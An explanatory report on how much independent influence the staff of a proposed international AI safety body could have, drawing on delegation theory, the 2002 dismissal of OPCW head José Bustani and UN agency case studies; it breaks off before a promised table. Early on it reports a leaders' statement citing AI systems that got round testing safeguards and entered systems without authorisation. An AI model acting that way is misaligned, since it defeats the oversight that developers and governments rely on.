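# How much independent influence could the staff of an international AI safety body have?

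## What would the staff of an international AI safety body do, and what counts as independent influence?

An international AI safety body would be an organisation that governments set up jointly to oversee the most capable AI systems. Diplomats and ministers would represent the member governments and vote. The staff, or secretariat, would be permanent employees of the organisation itself, working under an executive head such as a director general.

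No global body can set standards for AI companies, check compliance, and call governments together when a system becomes too dangerous. In the autumn of 2026, the leaders of some twenty countries asked United Nations (UN) members to explore creating one, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for independent oversight of AI risks. If governments pursue this, they will have to decide who hires the staff, what information the staff can see, and what they can do without permission. These decisions matter mainly if the staff can change what governments do. If the staff only carry out what the strongest members have already agreed, the decisions will mostly affect how the office is run.

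The systems in question are frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A model at the frontier this year will be ordinary before long, so an overseer would have to keep updating which systems it covers. Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from such systems, either because someone misuses one (to attack a power grid, say) or because people lose control of it. Governments find this risk hard to manage for three reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without its developer expecting them, and testers can miss them. Once a model is in wide use, its developer may be unable to stop people from using it to cause harm. Models and the knowledge of how to build them also spread, and a safeguard in one country does little about a copy in another.

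### What leaders have proposed

The most specific request came from national leaders. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, started it, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026, in Finnish). In the full statement, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories point to recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without authorisation. They want companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN member states to "explore creating"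 an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds (agreed levels of dangerous ability).

The statement came out on 21 September 2026 with 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission, and other leaders could still join. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), on the technology news site The Next Web, reported that 21 countries and the Commission had joined by the next day. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not joined, although the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

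Much of the staff's future job depends on the wording of the request. Stanciuc paraphrased it as a body that would "verify compliance", which is considerably stronger than what the leaders signed. Staff who verify compliance examine a company's or state's models and records and report whether it has kept its promises, whereas staff who enable verification might only agree on test methods and train evaluators, while national authorities did all the checking. The leaders also didn't say who would employ the "qualified evaluators" they wanted companies to admit, or who would declare that a system had crossed a threshold. If the staff could declare it, they could trigger a meeting of governments on their own judgement, but if the members had to vote first, a few governments might be able to block the declaration.

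Guterres made a broader request two months later, at the close of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November. He urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put independent, credible oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another. The next day he told the UN Security Council that cooperation should mean common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He also said accountability must reach the companies that build the systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He doesn't specify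 a new agency or its staff in either report, so "independent oversight" could mean an inspectorate or a committee of professors that meets twice a year.

Both requests face the same political obstacle. The United States sees no need for global controls, while China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In September, President Donald Trump gathered leading technology executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports. The UN has a forum and a panel, but neither can inspect a company or order one to do anything. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the forum's first session, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all 193 member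 states met in Geneva in the summer of 2026 with the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI before them.

### Who may decide what

Most international organisations have roughly the same parts. A treaty or a resolution creates the body and lists its tasks. All the member governments meet in an assembly, perhaps once a year, to approve the budget and the broad direction. A smaller governing board, also made up of governments, meets more often and takes most of the binding decisions. The members choose the executive head, who runs the organisation day to day and appoints most of the staff. Many bodies also have panels of outside experts, often academics, who advise or write reports but draw their salaries elsewhere. These experts are not staff, though staff may organise their meetings and help with their drafts.

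Suppose forty governments have set up an AI agency along these lines, and its members have agreed to hold back any model that could run a serious cyberattack by itself. A tester on the agency's staff examines a company's new model and concludes that it probably can. The tester may record that finding but has little authority to do more. The executive head decides whether the finding is solid enough to send to the board, and may first ask an expert panel to check the method. The board votes on whether to ask the company's home government to delay the release. That government then decides, under its own law, whether to order a delay. The company must obey the government's order but has no duty to obey the agency.

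Formally, then, the staff have decided almost nothing. But they chose which company's model to test first, classified a borderline result, and wrote the document that forty delegations had in front of them when they voted. Most of those delegations had no testers of their own. The list of formal powers doesn't show whether any of this changed what happened.

### The counterfactual test

Independent influence is a change in a decision, or in its effects, that would not have happened if the staff had been absent or had acted differently. This is called a counterfactual test because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

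If the board votes for the delay, the staff's influence depends on what would have happened without their finding. If the home government had its own testers, already knew about the problem and was going to order the delay anyway, the staff changed nothing, however good their work was. If no government knew and the model would otherwise have gone on sale, the delay was due to the staff's finding. If a government would have found out three weeks later, the staff's influence amounts to three weeks, which could be trivial or decisive depending on the release date.

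The definition allows two kinds of comparison, which can lead to different conclusions. Without any staff, perhaps nobody would have tested the model. If the staff had tested another company first, they might have reached the same finding a fortnight later. In that case, having a staff mattered a great deal, but their choice of which company to test first mattered little. Anyone designing a body should care about both, because the case for paying for a secretariat depends on what would be missing without one, and the case for giving its members discretion depends on what they do with it.

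The words "or in its effects" matter too, because governments often agree on a phrase and leave others to work out its meaning. If a board requires companies to give evaluators "sufficient access", somebody has to write a manual specifying whether this means using a chat window or examining the inside of the model. Staff who write that manual may change what companies have to do even though the wording of the board's decision stays the same.

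Suppose the staff and the Canadian delegation each bring a workable draft of the same rule, and governments pick the staff's but would have adopted either. By the test, the staff had no influence, because the rule would have passed without them. This can look unfair, but Canada would also have had no influence if governments had picked its draft. Counterfactual reasoning is well known for giving this odd result when there are two sufficient causes. The verdict still seems right for a government that wants to know what it would lose by doing without a secretariat, since in this case it would have lost nothing.

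### What influence is not

Influence is different from autonomy, which is the staff's freedom to form their own aims and act on them. An executive head who can publish any report without asking the board has a lot of autonomy, but it brings no influence if no government reads the reports. A tester who follows a fixed protocol exactly has almost no autonomy, yet a surprising result from that protocol may change the outcome of a vote. A body could therefore give its staff more autonomy without increasing their influence, and staff who are tightly controlled may still have influence.

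Activity is also a poor guide to influence. Secretariats' annual reports list their meetings, documents, training courses and inspections because these are easy to count. An agency that runs three model evaluations in a year might change more releases than one that runs two hundred.

It is harder to separate the staff's influence from that of the organisation as a whole. If the forty governments in the example vote to stop buying from companies that refuse testing, their purchasing power may change how companies behave, even though newspapers will report that "the agency" forced the change. To find the staff's share, one has to imagine the same board, votes and treaty without the secretariat, and ask what would be different. Similarly, if ministers act on a report by a panel of outside scientists, the influence belongs to the scientists, unless the staff changed the report or who wrote it,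 or brought it to ministers who would otherwise have missed it.

### Why getting what you want proves little

It is tempting to judge the staff's influence by whether governments decided what the staff wanted, but this can be very misleading. The invented cases below show why, using an agency whose staff want companies to report serious incidents within 3 days.

| Deadline the staff wanted | Deadline governments would have set alone | Deadline adopted | Did the staff have influence? |
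|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3 days | 3 days | No. They got exactly what they wanted, and would have got it anyway |
| 3 days | 30 days | 3 days | Yes, a great deal |
| 3 days | 30 days | 15 days | Yes, although they missed their aim by 12 days |
| 3 days | 15 days | 30 days | Yes, in the wrong direction, perhaps because governments resented the pressure |

Judging the staff's independent influence requires knowing what deadline governments would have set alone, but observers can see only the deadline the staff wanted and the deadline adopted.

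Outcomes would often match the staff's wishes even if the staff had no influence. Staff and governments may read the same alarming incident report and draw the same conclusion. Governments tend to choose executive heads whose views they find acceptable, so there is some agreement from the start. Experienced staff also learn what the members will accept and ask for that. A secretariat that proposes only what is sure to pass will have a perfect record of success, which may reflect its caution. A powerful government may also prefer to have the staff propose one of its ideas, because other countries will accept it more easily from a neutral source.

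Guterres's own call is a useful case because he is an executive head who was trying to move governments. If they agree on a framework by November 2027, the agreement would not by itself show that he influenced them. Stubb, Støre and the others had asked for something similar two months before he spoke in Barbados, and he leaves office at the end of December 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Showing that he or his staff had influence would require more specific evidence, such as evidence that governments began talks because he asked, or that they would have taken three years without his one-year deadline. Researchers look for such evidence in successive drafts, interviews with negotiators, and comparisons between similar decisions in which staff took a larger or smaller part. None of these methods can establish for certain what would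 have happened without the staff's involvement, so most findings about staff influence are matters of degree.

### Three routes to influence

Staff without a vote can still change decisions in three main ways, all of which would apply in the kind of body that leaders are now discussing.

One kind of influence is agenda-setting, which means affecting what governments discuss, when they discuss it and which draft text they start from. Somebody would have to propose the capability thresholds in the September statement before governments could argue about them, and governments with no AI specialists of their own might well start from the numbers the staff proposed.

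Verification means checking whether a state or company is doing what it declared or promised. Staff who do this can influence governments by giving them facts they lack. An inspector who finds an undeclared model cannot punish anyone, but the finding makes it harder for governments to act as if they did not know about it. This influence depends heavily on access, and the leaders' phrase "enable verification" leaves it unclear whether international staff would have access.

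The last is scientific assessment, an organised review of existing research, written to inform governments. Outside scientists usually write the text and governments often approve the summary, so the staff have less room for influence, and their influence is harder to see. They can affect such things as who is invited to write, which questions the outline includes, and how disagreements among the authors are presented to ministers.

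## Why do governments give international staff discretion, and how do they take it back?

Governments hire international staff, and leave them some discretion, when writing every rule and running every test themselves would cost more or convince fewer people. Political scientists disagree about what staff can do with that discretion and how easily governments can take it back.

### Staff as agents

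In economics, principal-agent theory describes an owner (the principal) who hires a manager (the agent) but can't watch everything the manager does. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy* (2006), applied it to international organisations, with member governments as the principal. Governments delegate partly to save effort, since one team of testers can serve forty countries, and partly to get expertise that most of them lack. They also delegate to make their promises credible, since a government's promise not to go easy on its own companies is easier to believe when inspectors it cannot sack do the checking.

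Expertise also lets staff act more independently. A tester knows how hard the team looked for a dangerous ability and how uncertain the result was, but a delegate who reads the two-page summary does not. Staff can use this extra knowledge to work less hard than they promised or to pursue their own aims.

On this theory, governments should grant staff more discretion when a subject is uncertain, and less when the staff's preferences differ from their own. Suppose the members of an AI agency must set a waiting period between a model's safety test and its release. If they guess, they will miss the right length by ten days on average. The staff can work out the right length, but they are more cautious than the members and always add four days. The members should delegate, because the staff's error is smaller than their own would be. If the staff always added fifteen days, the members would do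 better to guess. They could also compromise by letting the staff choose within limits, say between 20 and 40 days.

Governments that only want expertise should hire like-minded staff and keep the power to overrule them. But if they also want others to believe their promises, they need staff whom they can't easily overrule, because others are unlikely to trust officials whom one side can dismiss. Christensen and Yesilkagit (2018), in *International public administrations*, describe these two arrangements with terms from research on national civil services. In an "agency bargain", officials do what politicians want and have little autonomy. In a "trustee bargain", they judge the public good for themselves, within an area that politicians do not control. Members of the same organisation may disagree about which bargain they have made, and they disagreed badly in the chemical weapons case below.

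### Staff as authorities

Barnett and Finnemore (1999) argue in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* that the economic theories explain why governments create international organisations but pay little attention to how these behave afterwards. Drawing on Max Weber, the German sociologist of bureaucracy, they trace the power of these organisations to control over expertise and information, as principal-agent theorists would, but also to people's respect for offices that work by impersonal rules. A government that would refuse a demand from a rival may accept the same demand from an official who seems expert and impartial. Staff also define categories that governments then act on, such as what counts as a "serious incident" with an AI system.

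Staff can also develop dysfunctions of their own. They may apply a rule where it doesn't fit, or make exceptions so often that they become normal practice. *Rules for the World* (Barnett and Finnemore, 2004) describes how staff at the UN refugee agency came to see going home as the best outcome for refugees and gradually loosened the rule that return must be voluntary. In the mid-1990s the agency helped to return Rohingya refugees from Bangladesh to Burma. Host countries and donors wanted returns too, but Barnett and Finnemore attribute much of the agency's role to the staff's own habits of thought.

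The two theories often fit the same facts, since a respected expert usually also knows more than the audience. They make different predictions if the large members of an AI agency build test laboratories as good as the agency's. Principal-agent theory predicts that the staff's influence over those members should then mostly disappear, because it rested on knowing more. Barnett and Finnemore's theory predicts that some of it should survive, because Brazil or Kenya may trust the agency's finding over an American or a Chinese one.

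They also suggest different remedies for failure. Governments should watch staff more closely if they fail because they are pursuing private aims, but more rules and reporting could make things worse if staff fail by following their own rules too faithfully.

*International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) contradicts the simple calculation above. It finds that officials of existing organisations often help governments design new ones, and that they gain discretion even when they openly oppose what governments want. This doesn't show that Barnett and Finnemore are right, because the paper explains the pattern within principal-agent theory, arguing that discretion "sweetens the pot" for officials. Christensen and Yesilkagit also point out that if staff have authority simply because they belong to a rule-following bureaucracy, as Barnett and Finnemore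 argue, it is unclear why some secretariats have so much more influence than others. They also doubt that anyone could test the claim.

### The sceptical view

Many scholars think both theories exaggerate. *Avoiding disciplinary garbage cans* (Ege, Bauer and colleagues, 2021), written by researchers who study secretariats, acknowledges that a large share of research on international relations still treats secretariats as fairly irrelevant and explains decisions by the interests and unequal power of states. On this view, staff have discretion over whatever the powerful states don't care about. They may decide matters of presentation, and perhaps the method, but they lose that discretion as soon as their choice harms a major power's interests.

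The political scientist Randall Stone argued in *Controlling Institutions* (2011), drawing largely on the International Monetary Fund, that in ordinary times members follow the formal rules, which give smaller countries and staff a real say. When the leading state has an urgent interest, it intervenes informally and gets its way. Other members tolerate this because the organisation would be worth much less to them without that state, but they would stop if it happened too often.

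If Stone is right, a lack of open conflict doesn't show that staff are free, because cautious staff rarely give the leading state a reason to step in. Open conflicts reveal more about staff independence, but they are unusual by definition.

### Narrow mandates

Governments can control staff most easily by granting them little authority in the first place. If the founding treaty doesn't let inspectors into a company's building, governments don't need to supervise what inspectors do there.

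However, mandates constrain staff less than they appear to. According to research that Christensen and Yesilkagit review, the secretariat of the World Trade Organization gained considerable influence despite its limited formal role, because its staff built up technical knowledge over the years. Ege and colleagues note that staff elsewhere have brought in outside experts to help them move into areas beyond their mandate.

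Members can also have trouble narrowing a mandate once they have widened it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty that bans such weapons. In June 2018 its members adopted a British-led proposal for a team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that a Russian-backed attempt to restrain the OPCW failed that November by 82 votes to 30. Governments that dislike a power do better to refuse it at the start, because they may later need a majority to remove it.

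### Removing the head: José Bustani, 2002

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in May 1997. In May 2000 the member states renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year early, extending his term to May 2005. By January 2002 the United States, which paid 22 per cent of the budget, was trying to remove him.

*Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that the United States, together with Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, first quietly approached Brazil to secure the departure of José Bustani, the Brazilian director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). When that failed, the United States put a motion of no confidence to the Executive Council, the OPCW's 41-member governing board. Seventeen members supported the motion, far short of the required two-thirds of all members,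 while five opposed it and 18 abstained.

The United States then asked for a special session of all the member states, where a motion was easier to pass because it needed two-thirds of the members present and voting, and abstentions didn't count. On 22 April 2002, 48 states voted to dismiss Bustani immediately, 7 voted against and 43 abstained, according to the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002). Russia, China, Brazil and Mexico were among the seven, and France was among those abstaining. The 48 made up 87 per cent of the votes cast but a third of the organisation's 145 members.

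The American case against Bustani was mainly about management. Ambassador Donald Mahley accused him of deficit spending, arbitrary personnel decisions, disdain for the council and a failure to give it reliable financial information (Mahley (2002), in *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*). The United States also objected to his policies. Brugger reported that Bustani had offered OPCW inspectors to the UN agencies responsible for inspecting Iraq, which the United States thought was none of his business. An American official said that his attempt to remove his Australian deputy, John Gee, had been the last straw.

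Bustani replied that the real complaint was his independence. In his speech (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session*, 2002), he said that he had insisted on equal access for inspectors in every country and had sought Iraq's membership because members had told him to make the treaty universal. He added that the auditors had found nothing wrong and that the United States had refused an independent inquiry. His account has become more popular because the United States invaded Iraq eleven months after the vote, but the documents from the session don't show how much Iraq mattered compared with the finances.

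The other members faced financial pressure. An OPCW official told Brugger that the United States had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. Bustani put the sum at six million euros, half of that year's American contribution, and asked delegates whether the organisation's independence was "this cheap". Hansard (2002), the British parliamentary record, shows that the British government didn't mention dues when it explained its vote. It said that Bustani had lost the confidence of many council members and that the treaty's long-term viability came first.

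Bustani's defence of independence was inconsistent, if Mahley's account is right. Mahley told the session that on 5 April Bustani had written to foreign ministers that he would give major contributors no special treatment. On the same day, Mahley said, Bustani had privately offered to replace his deputy with an American "freely chosen by the United States" if that would make the special session unnecessary. The United States refused and read the offer aloud. A threat of removal can therefore influence a head who is still in office, and if the United States had accepted, other members might never have known what it had gained.

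Three months after the vote, the members appointed an Argentine, Rogelio Pfirter, by acclamation. Gee was to run the organisation in the meantime.

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision that the tribunal could not review. The tribunal ruled for him in July 2003. Its *Judgment No. 2232* held that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision even when the motives are political. The judges accepted that grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after the official had been able to present a defence to an independent and impartial body. They reasoned that if members could dismiss a head whenever they liked, staff would be open to pressure and political change. They set the dismissal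 aside and awarded him his salary to May 2005, less any sums already paid when he left, plus 50,000 euros in moral damages and 5,000 in costs.

He hadn't asked for his job back, so the members still got the new director-general they wanted. The ruling made removing a head cost money and required a fair procedure, but the amount was small for an organisation whose largest member contributed 12 million euros a year.

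The two sides had different bargains in mind. The day after the vote, Mahley compared the member states to shareholders and said that the director-general "serves at their pleasure", although he added that the head should show creativity and was no "mere functionary" (Mahley (2002), in *Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley*). That is close to an agency bargain, whereas the judges described something much closer to a trustee bargain, in which a fixed term protects the head from the people who granted it. The chemical weapons treaty didn't specify who could dismiss the head and on what grounds. Anyone drafting a treaty for an AI agency could avoid this quarrel by specifying both.

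### Choosing the head: the UN in 2026

Governments can avoid dismissals by choosing carefully whom they appoint. A candidate for UN Secretary-General needs at least nine votes in the 15-member Security Council and no veto from its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). The General Assembly of all 193 members then makes the appointment, and it has never rejected the council's choice, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026).

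António Guterres leaves on 31 December 2026, and by 4 December the council had not agreed on a successor. In mid-October none of the seven candidates then running had the support of all five permanent members, according to ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026). An eighth candidate joined late. The council held its tenth secret straw poll on 30 November, and ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives these results for four of the eight:

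| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among the "discourage" votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica), UN trade chief | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates), diplomat | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana), UN ambassador | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina), UN nuclear chief | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan would have won the race for UN secretary-general easily without the veto. Grossi, who runs the UN's nuclear inspectorate, drew the most opposition of the four candidates. The ballots are secret and nobody has to give reasons, so we can't tell whether his inspection work was the cause. Public objections to the candidates range widely. AsiaOne's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that a group of Republican lawmakers wants Washington to veto Grynspan over her alleged pro-abortion views, while human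 rights groups criticise Nusseibeh over accusations that her country backs a paramilitary force in Sudan, which it denies. By tradition, it is also Latin America's turn to fill the post.

If the UN hasn't chosen a new Secretary-General by 31 December, it has no rule to follow, because its Charter doesn't cover a vacancy. Guterres has said he won't stay on as caretaker, according to IANS's *UN may need contingency plan if Security Council deadlock on next Secretary-General* (2026), which describes two precedents. During the Korean War, the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, and the General Assembly extended his term by three years without the council's recommendation. After Dag Hammarskjöld died in 1961, France objected to U Thant of Burma but then accepted him as acting head, and he got a full term a year later. Some diplomats now expect one of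 the under-secretaries-general to act as caretaker.

Daniel Safran-Hon, a former UN official, said in The Straits Times that the staff could keep basic operations running without a head but couldn't make senior appointments or settle the budget. A deadlock over who becomes head therefore takes discretion away from the whole secretariat, even if no government intends it.

Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention think tank, defends the veto in the same article. He calls the process irrational but thinks it may be necessary to get a leader whom the big powers will listen to. Critics say Guterres has lost that influence by falling out with both Washington and Moscow. If Gowan is right, an AI agency whose head was chosen over American or Chinese objections would have more autonomy and perhaps less influence. The risk of keeping the veto is that five governments that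 disagree about AI and much else will agree only on a candidate who has never displeased any of them.

### Budgets and earmarked funding

Governments can restrict staff without changing their mandate by funding only part of it. According to State Department figures cited in Brugger, the OPCW was carrying out only 55 per cent of its planned inspections in 2002, although its inspectors still had all their legal powers. The US government blamed bad management, while Bustani, the OPCW's director-general, blamed "chronic underfunding". He told a special session of member states that the next year's workload required 47 more staff and a budget increase of over 20 per cent, but that the major contributors would accept 10 per cent at most.

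Earmarked funding lets a donor steer staff without persuading other members. Ege and colleagues recount how governments have for decades paid extra for activities they favour, bypassing an organisation's collective decisions and creating what one scholar calls "national fiefdoms" inside it. Staff may welcome the money, and some of it pays for good work that the regular budget would never cover. But a unit that depends on one donor's grant has a strong reason to study what that donor wants studied. An AI agency could end up with an excellent team on the misuse of models by terrorists and nobody working on a risk that embarrasses the donor's companies.

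A shortage of cash in 2025 and 2026 forced the UN to cut jobs, and ABC News reports that the Trump administration's funding cuts have hit it hard. Across-the-board cuts like these are a clumsy way to control staff because they reduce work the funding government likes as well as work it dislikes.

### Seconded staff and informal pressure

Governments can also lend staff to an organisation. Seconded staff bring skills that the organisation can't afford, which would matter for an AI agency competing with company salaries, but they are often paid by their home government and expect to return to it. The chemical weapons treaty forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, but this ban is hard to enforce when staff can guess what a future employer would want without being told.

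Secondment could also give a government information it can't get openly. Bustani said that soon after his election one member state tried to force him to hand over every inspection report, and that he refused. A seconded official with access to the files could have passed them on without asking him. According to the studies Ege and colleagues review, individual members bypass collective votes mainly through staffing, financing and commissioning evaluations.

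Governments can also apply informal pressure from outside the organisation. The approach to Brazil in 2002, a private request from one government to another, is typical of what Stone describes. Such requests are deniable and leave no vote to count, so researchers who rely on official records will miss most of them.

### Bypassing the body, or leaving it

Governments that can't control a secretariat may give its work to someone else. The Security Council had given the job of inspecting Iraq's weapons to separate UN inspectors, and when Bustani offered help from OPCW staff, the US government complained that he was trying to impose the OPCW on the council's business. President Trump's September 2026 agreement with technology executives would similarly take work away from an AI agency, because a government that relies on companies' promises needs international testers less.

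The furthest a government can go to take back discretion is to withdraw from the organisation. On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). It covers 66 organisations, 31 of them UN entities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities* (2026), from the tax research body IBFD, explains that for the UN entities, withdrawal means ending US participation or funding.

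A threat to leave usually gives a government more control than leaving does. In 2002 the United States still had dues to withhold and a vote to cast at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and it succeeded in having the director-general replaced. A government that has left can no longer vote on the head or the budget, so the staff have less reason to fear it, but its departure also limits what they can do. An AI agency that lost the United States as a member would be free of American pressure but would have no right to enter many of the companies it most needed to inspect.

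## How often do staff change decisions, and under what conditions?

Staff may shape most of what governments vote on, or hardly any of it, even where governments can dismiss the director-general or cut the budget. Nobody has counted how often staff change decisions across international organisations as a whole. The closest thing to a count is *Under what conditions does bureaucracy matter* (Ege, Bauer and colleagues, 2022), which compared 17 decisions in four United Nations agencies and concluded that staff had influence over 11 of them (65 per cent). The sample is small and unusual, so the conditions under which staff had influence are more useful than the percentage.

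### Seventeen decisions in four agencies

The agencies were the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the World Health Organization (WHO), the International Labour Organization (ILO) and UNESCO, which deals with education, science and culture. The researchers surveyed staff, national delegations and outside groups online, asking which recent policies had mattered most. They didn't ask about the staff's role, to avoid filling the sample with cases where staff had succeeded. They began with six policies for each agency and kept the 17 for which their 69 interviews gave enough evidence. These include guidelines on managing soil, an emergency fund at the WHO and a reform of the ILO's governing board.

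The researchers defined influence by the counterfactual test, but looked only at the content of decisions. Coders read the interviews and documents and gave each case one of four scores.

| Score | What the evidence had to show |
|---|---|
| 0 | Staff had a clear preference but made no visible effort to promote it |
| 0.33 | Staff promoted their preference without success |
| 0.66 | Staff promoted it, and the decision reflected part of it |
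| 1 | Staff promoted it, and the decision reflected most of it |

Any score above 0.5 counted as influence. Ege and colleagues think these rules are strict and will lead to missed influence more often than to false findings of it. One example of missed influence is a 2019 resolution on community health workers, which Ethiopia and Ecuador drafted and WHO members adopted. The case scored 0 because the staff promoted no solution of their own. Yet the resolution urged countries to follow WHO guidelines, and the staff had brought together the experts to write them.

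The rules can also overstate staff influence, because staff may argue hard for something that governments would have chosen anyway. The researchers tried to trace each result to something the staff had done, but the score itself is based on effort and agreement.

### Having a will and having the means

Autonomy has two parts in this research. Autonomy of will is the staff's ability to form preferences that may differ from the members', and autonomy of action is their ability to act on those preferences. A secretariat might have either without the other, such as strong opinions but no money to act on them.

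The researchers inferred autonomy of will and autonomy of action from formal features of each organisation. Autonomy of will required both cohesion and what they called differentiation. Staff counted as cohesive if many had permanent contracts and they came from relatively few countries. The researchers judged differentiation by whether past heads had risen from inside the organisation and whether it had its own research unit. Autonomy of action required both formal powers, chiefly over the agenda of members' meetings, and resources, meaning enough staff and an income that didn't depend on voluntary gifts.

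On these measures, the FAO had only autonomy of will, the WHO had only autonomy of action, and the ILO and UNESCO had neither. The researchers also approached the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries whose secretariat has both kinds, but too few people there answered the survey.

Two more conditions describe the issue members are deciding. An issue is complex if dealing with it takes technical expertise or detailed knowledge of particular countries. It is contested if members disagree about the goal, and not only about how to reach it. Ege and colleagues expected complexity to help the staff, who may be the only ones with the necessary knowledge, but they made no prediction about contestation. Divisions among members give staff allies and a chance to mediate, but governments also tend to keep tighter control of decisions they are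 fighting over.

### When staff had influence

The researchers used qualitative comparative analysis, which groups cases by their combination of conditions and looks for combinations that reliably occur with the outcome. Staff had influence when at least two of these three conditions held: the staff had autonomy of will, the issue was complex, and the issue was contested. The three possible pairs of conditions cover nine of the 11 cases of influence.

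The method gives a consistency score, here 0.88 out of 1, which measures how reliably influence occurs with the three combinations. It also gives a coverage score, here 0.69, which measures how much of the influence they account for. It doesn't give an effect size in the usual sense, such as how many more decisions staff change when issues become more complex.

The FAO's 2017 climate change strategy belongs to the first combination. FAO staff led the work throughout and senior managers controlled the final draft, while members only asked some questions once they saw it. This counts as influence under the researchers' rules, but members seem to have been content to leave the document to the staff. The case therefore fits the sceptical view that staff decide what powerful states don't much care about.

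FAO staff met more resistance over nutrition. They proposed a new international conference and widened its focus from food supply to whole food systems, which brought in every form of malnutrition. Countries with large food industries opposed measures to make diets healthier. The staff consulted widely and gave up some minor points, and in 2014 governments adopted the Rome Declaration on Nutrition.

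WHO staff lacked autonomy of will, but they had a complex and contested issue, a global plan on noncommunicable diseases such as cancer and diabetes. *How do international bureaucrats affect policy outputs* (Ege, Bauer and Wagner, 2021) relies largely on a WHO official's account of the case. The staff asked a senior Norwegian health official to chair the decisive talks in 2012 and spent about a week preparing him. They had a list of 20 targets and hoped to keep at least half. Governments accepted nine, and the case scored 1. The WHO official said that staff can't say any of this publicly and must always say that member states are in charge.

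Staff tended to have no influence when governments agreed. Two combinations of conditions explain four of the six cases in which staff had no influence, and in both the staff lacked autonomy of will and the issue was uncontested. UNESCO's 2019 convention on recognising university qualifications is typical. The subject was complex, because 193 countries organise their universities differently, but governments agreed that they needed a convention. UNESCO's staff prepared the first draft, but some members already saw the convention as UNESCO's own project, so the staff took care to look impartial and cared more about getting an agreement than about its content.

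### Scoring one case: supply chains at the ILO

The ILO is unusual among UN agencies because representatives of employers and workers vote alongside governments. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,000 workers. The workers' group at the ILO wanted a new convention or recommendation to regulate supply chains. The employers' group thought new rules unnecessary and preferred voluntary action by companies. In 2016 the two groups and the governments agreed on a resolution.

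The researchers coded the issue as fully complex and fully contested, and rated the ILO's staff as lacking both kinds of autonomy. To score the staff's influence, they first needed evidence that the staff wanted something. An ILO official told them that the office was "firmly convinced" that the big problem was gaps in governance, a view the workers shared and the employers at first opposed.

There is also evidence that ILO staff tried to influence the outcome. In 2013, they worked with the workers' group and sympathetic governments to get supply chains considered for the agenda by 2016. They then wrote a background report arguing that existing regulation was inadequate, and prepared the first draft of the resolution.

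The last element was a match between the staff's wishes and the final text. Paragraph 15 distinguishes states' duty to pass and enforce labour laws from the responsibility of businesses. The official admitted pushing for this, saying "Guilty as charged". Paragraph 25 asks the ILO to review its standards and consider what else decent work in supply chains requires, which clearly went against the employers' opening position. The case scored 1.

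This seems too high. The same official who admitted pushing for paragraph 15 also insisted that staff at the conference only write down what delegates say. The workers had wanted more than a review, and the employers' spokesperson worked hard to persuade the employers, so the two groups might have settled on something like paragraph 25 without the staff. The staff probably made that easier, but it's hard to know whether they were decisive.

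The score also covers only the text of the resolution. Ege and colleagues' interviewees said the ILO found it very hard to turn it into a plan of action because the employers' group kept resisting. The staff may have had a good deal of influence over the wording but very little over what happened in factories.

### How much depends on the FAO

All five decisions made under high autonomy of will come from the FAO, and its staff had influence over every one. Anything else peculiar to the FAO, such as its subject or the people who happened to work there, could explain the same result. A companion chapter by Bauer, Ege and Wagner, in *Conditions of Influence*, lists the conditions for each case. Sorting the cases by agency gives this picture:

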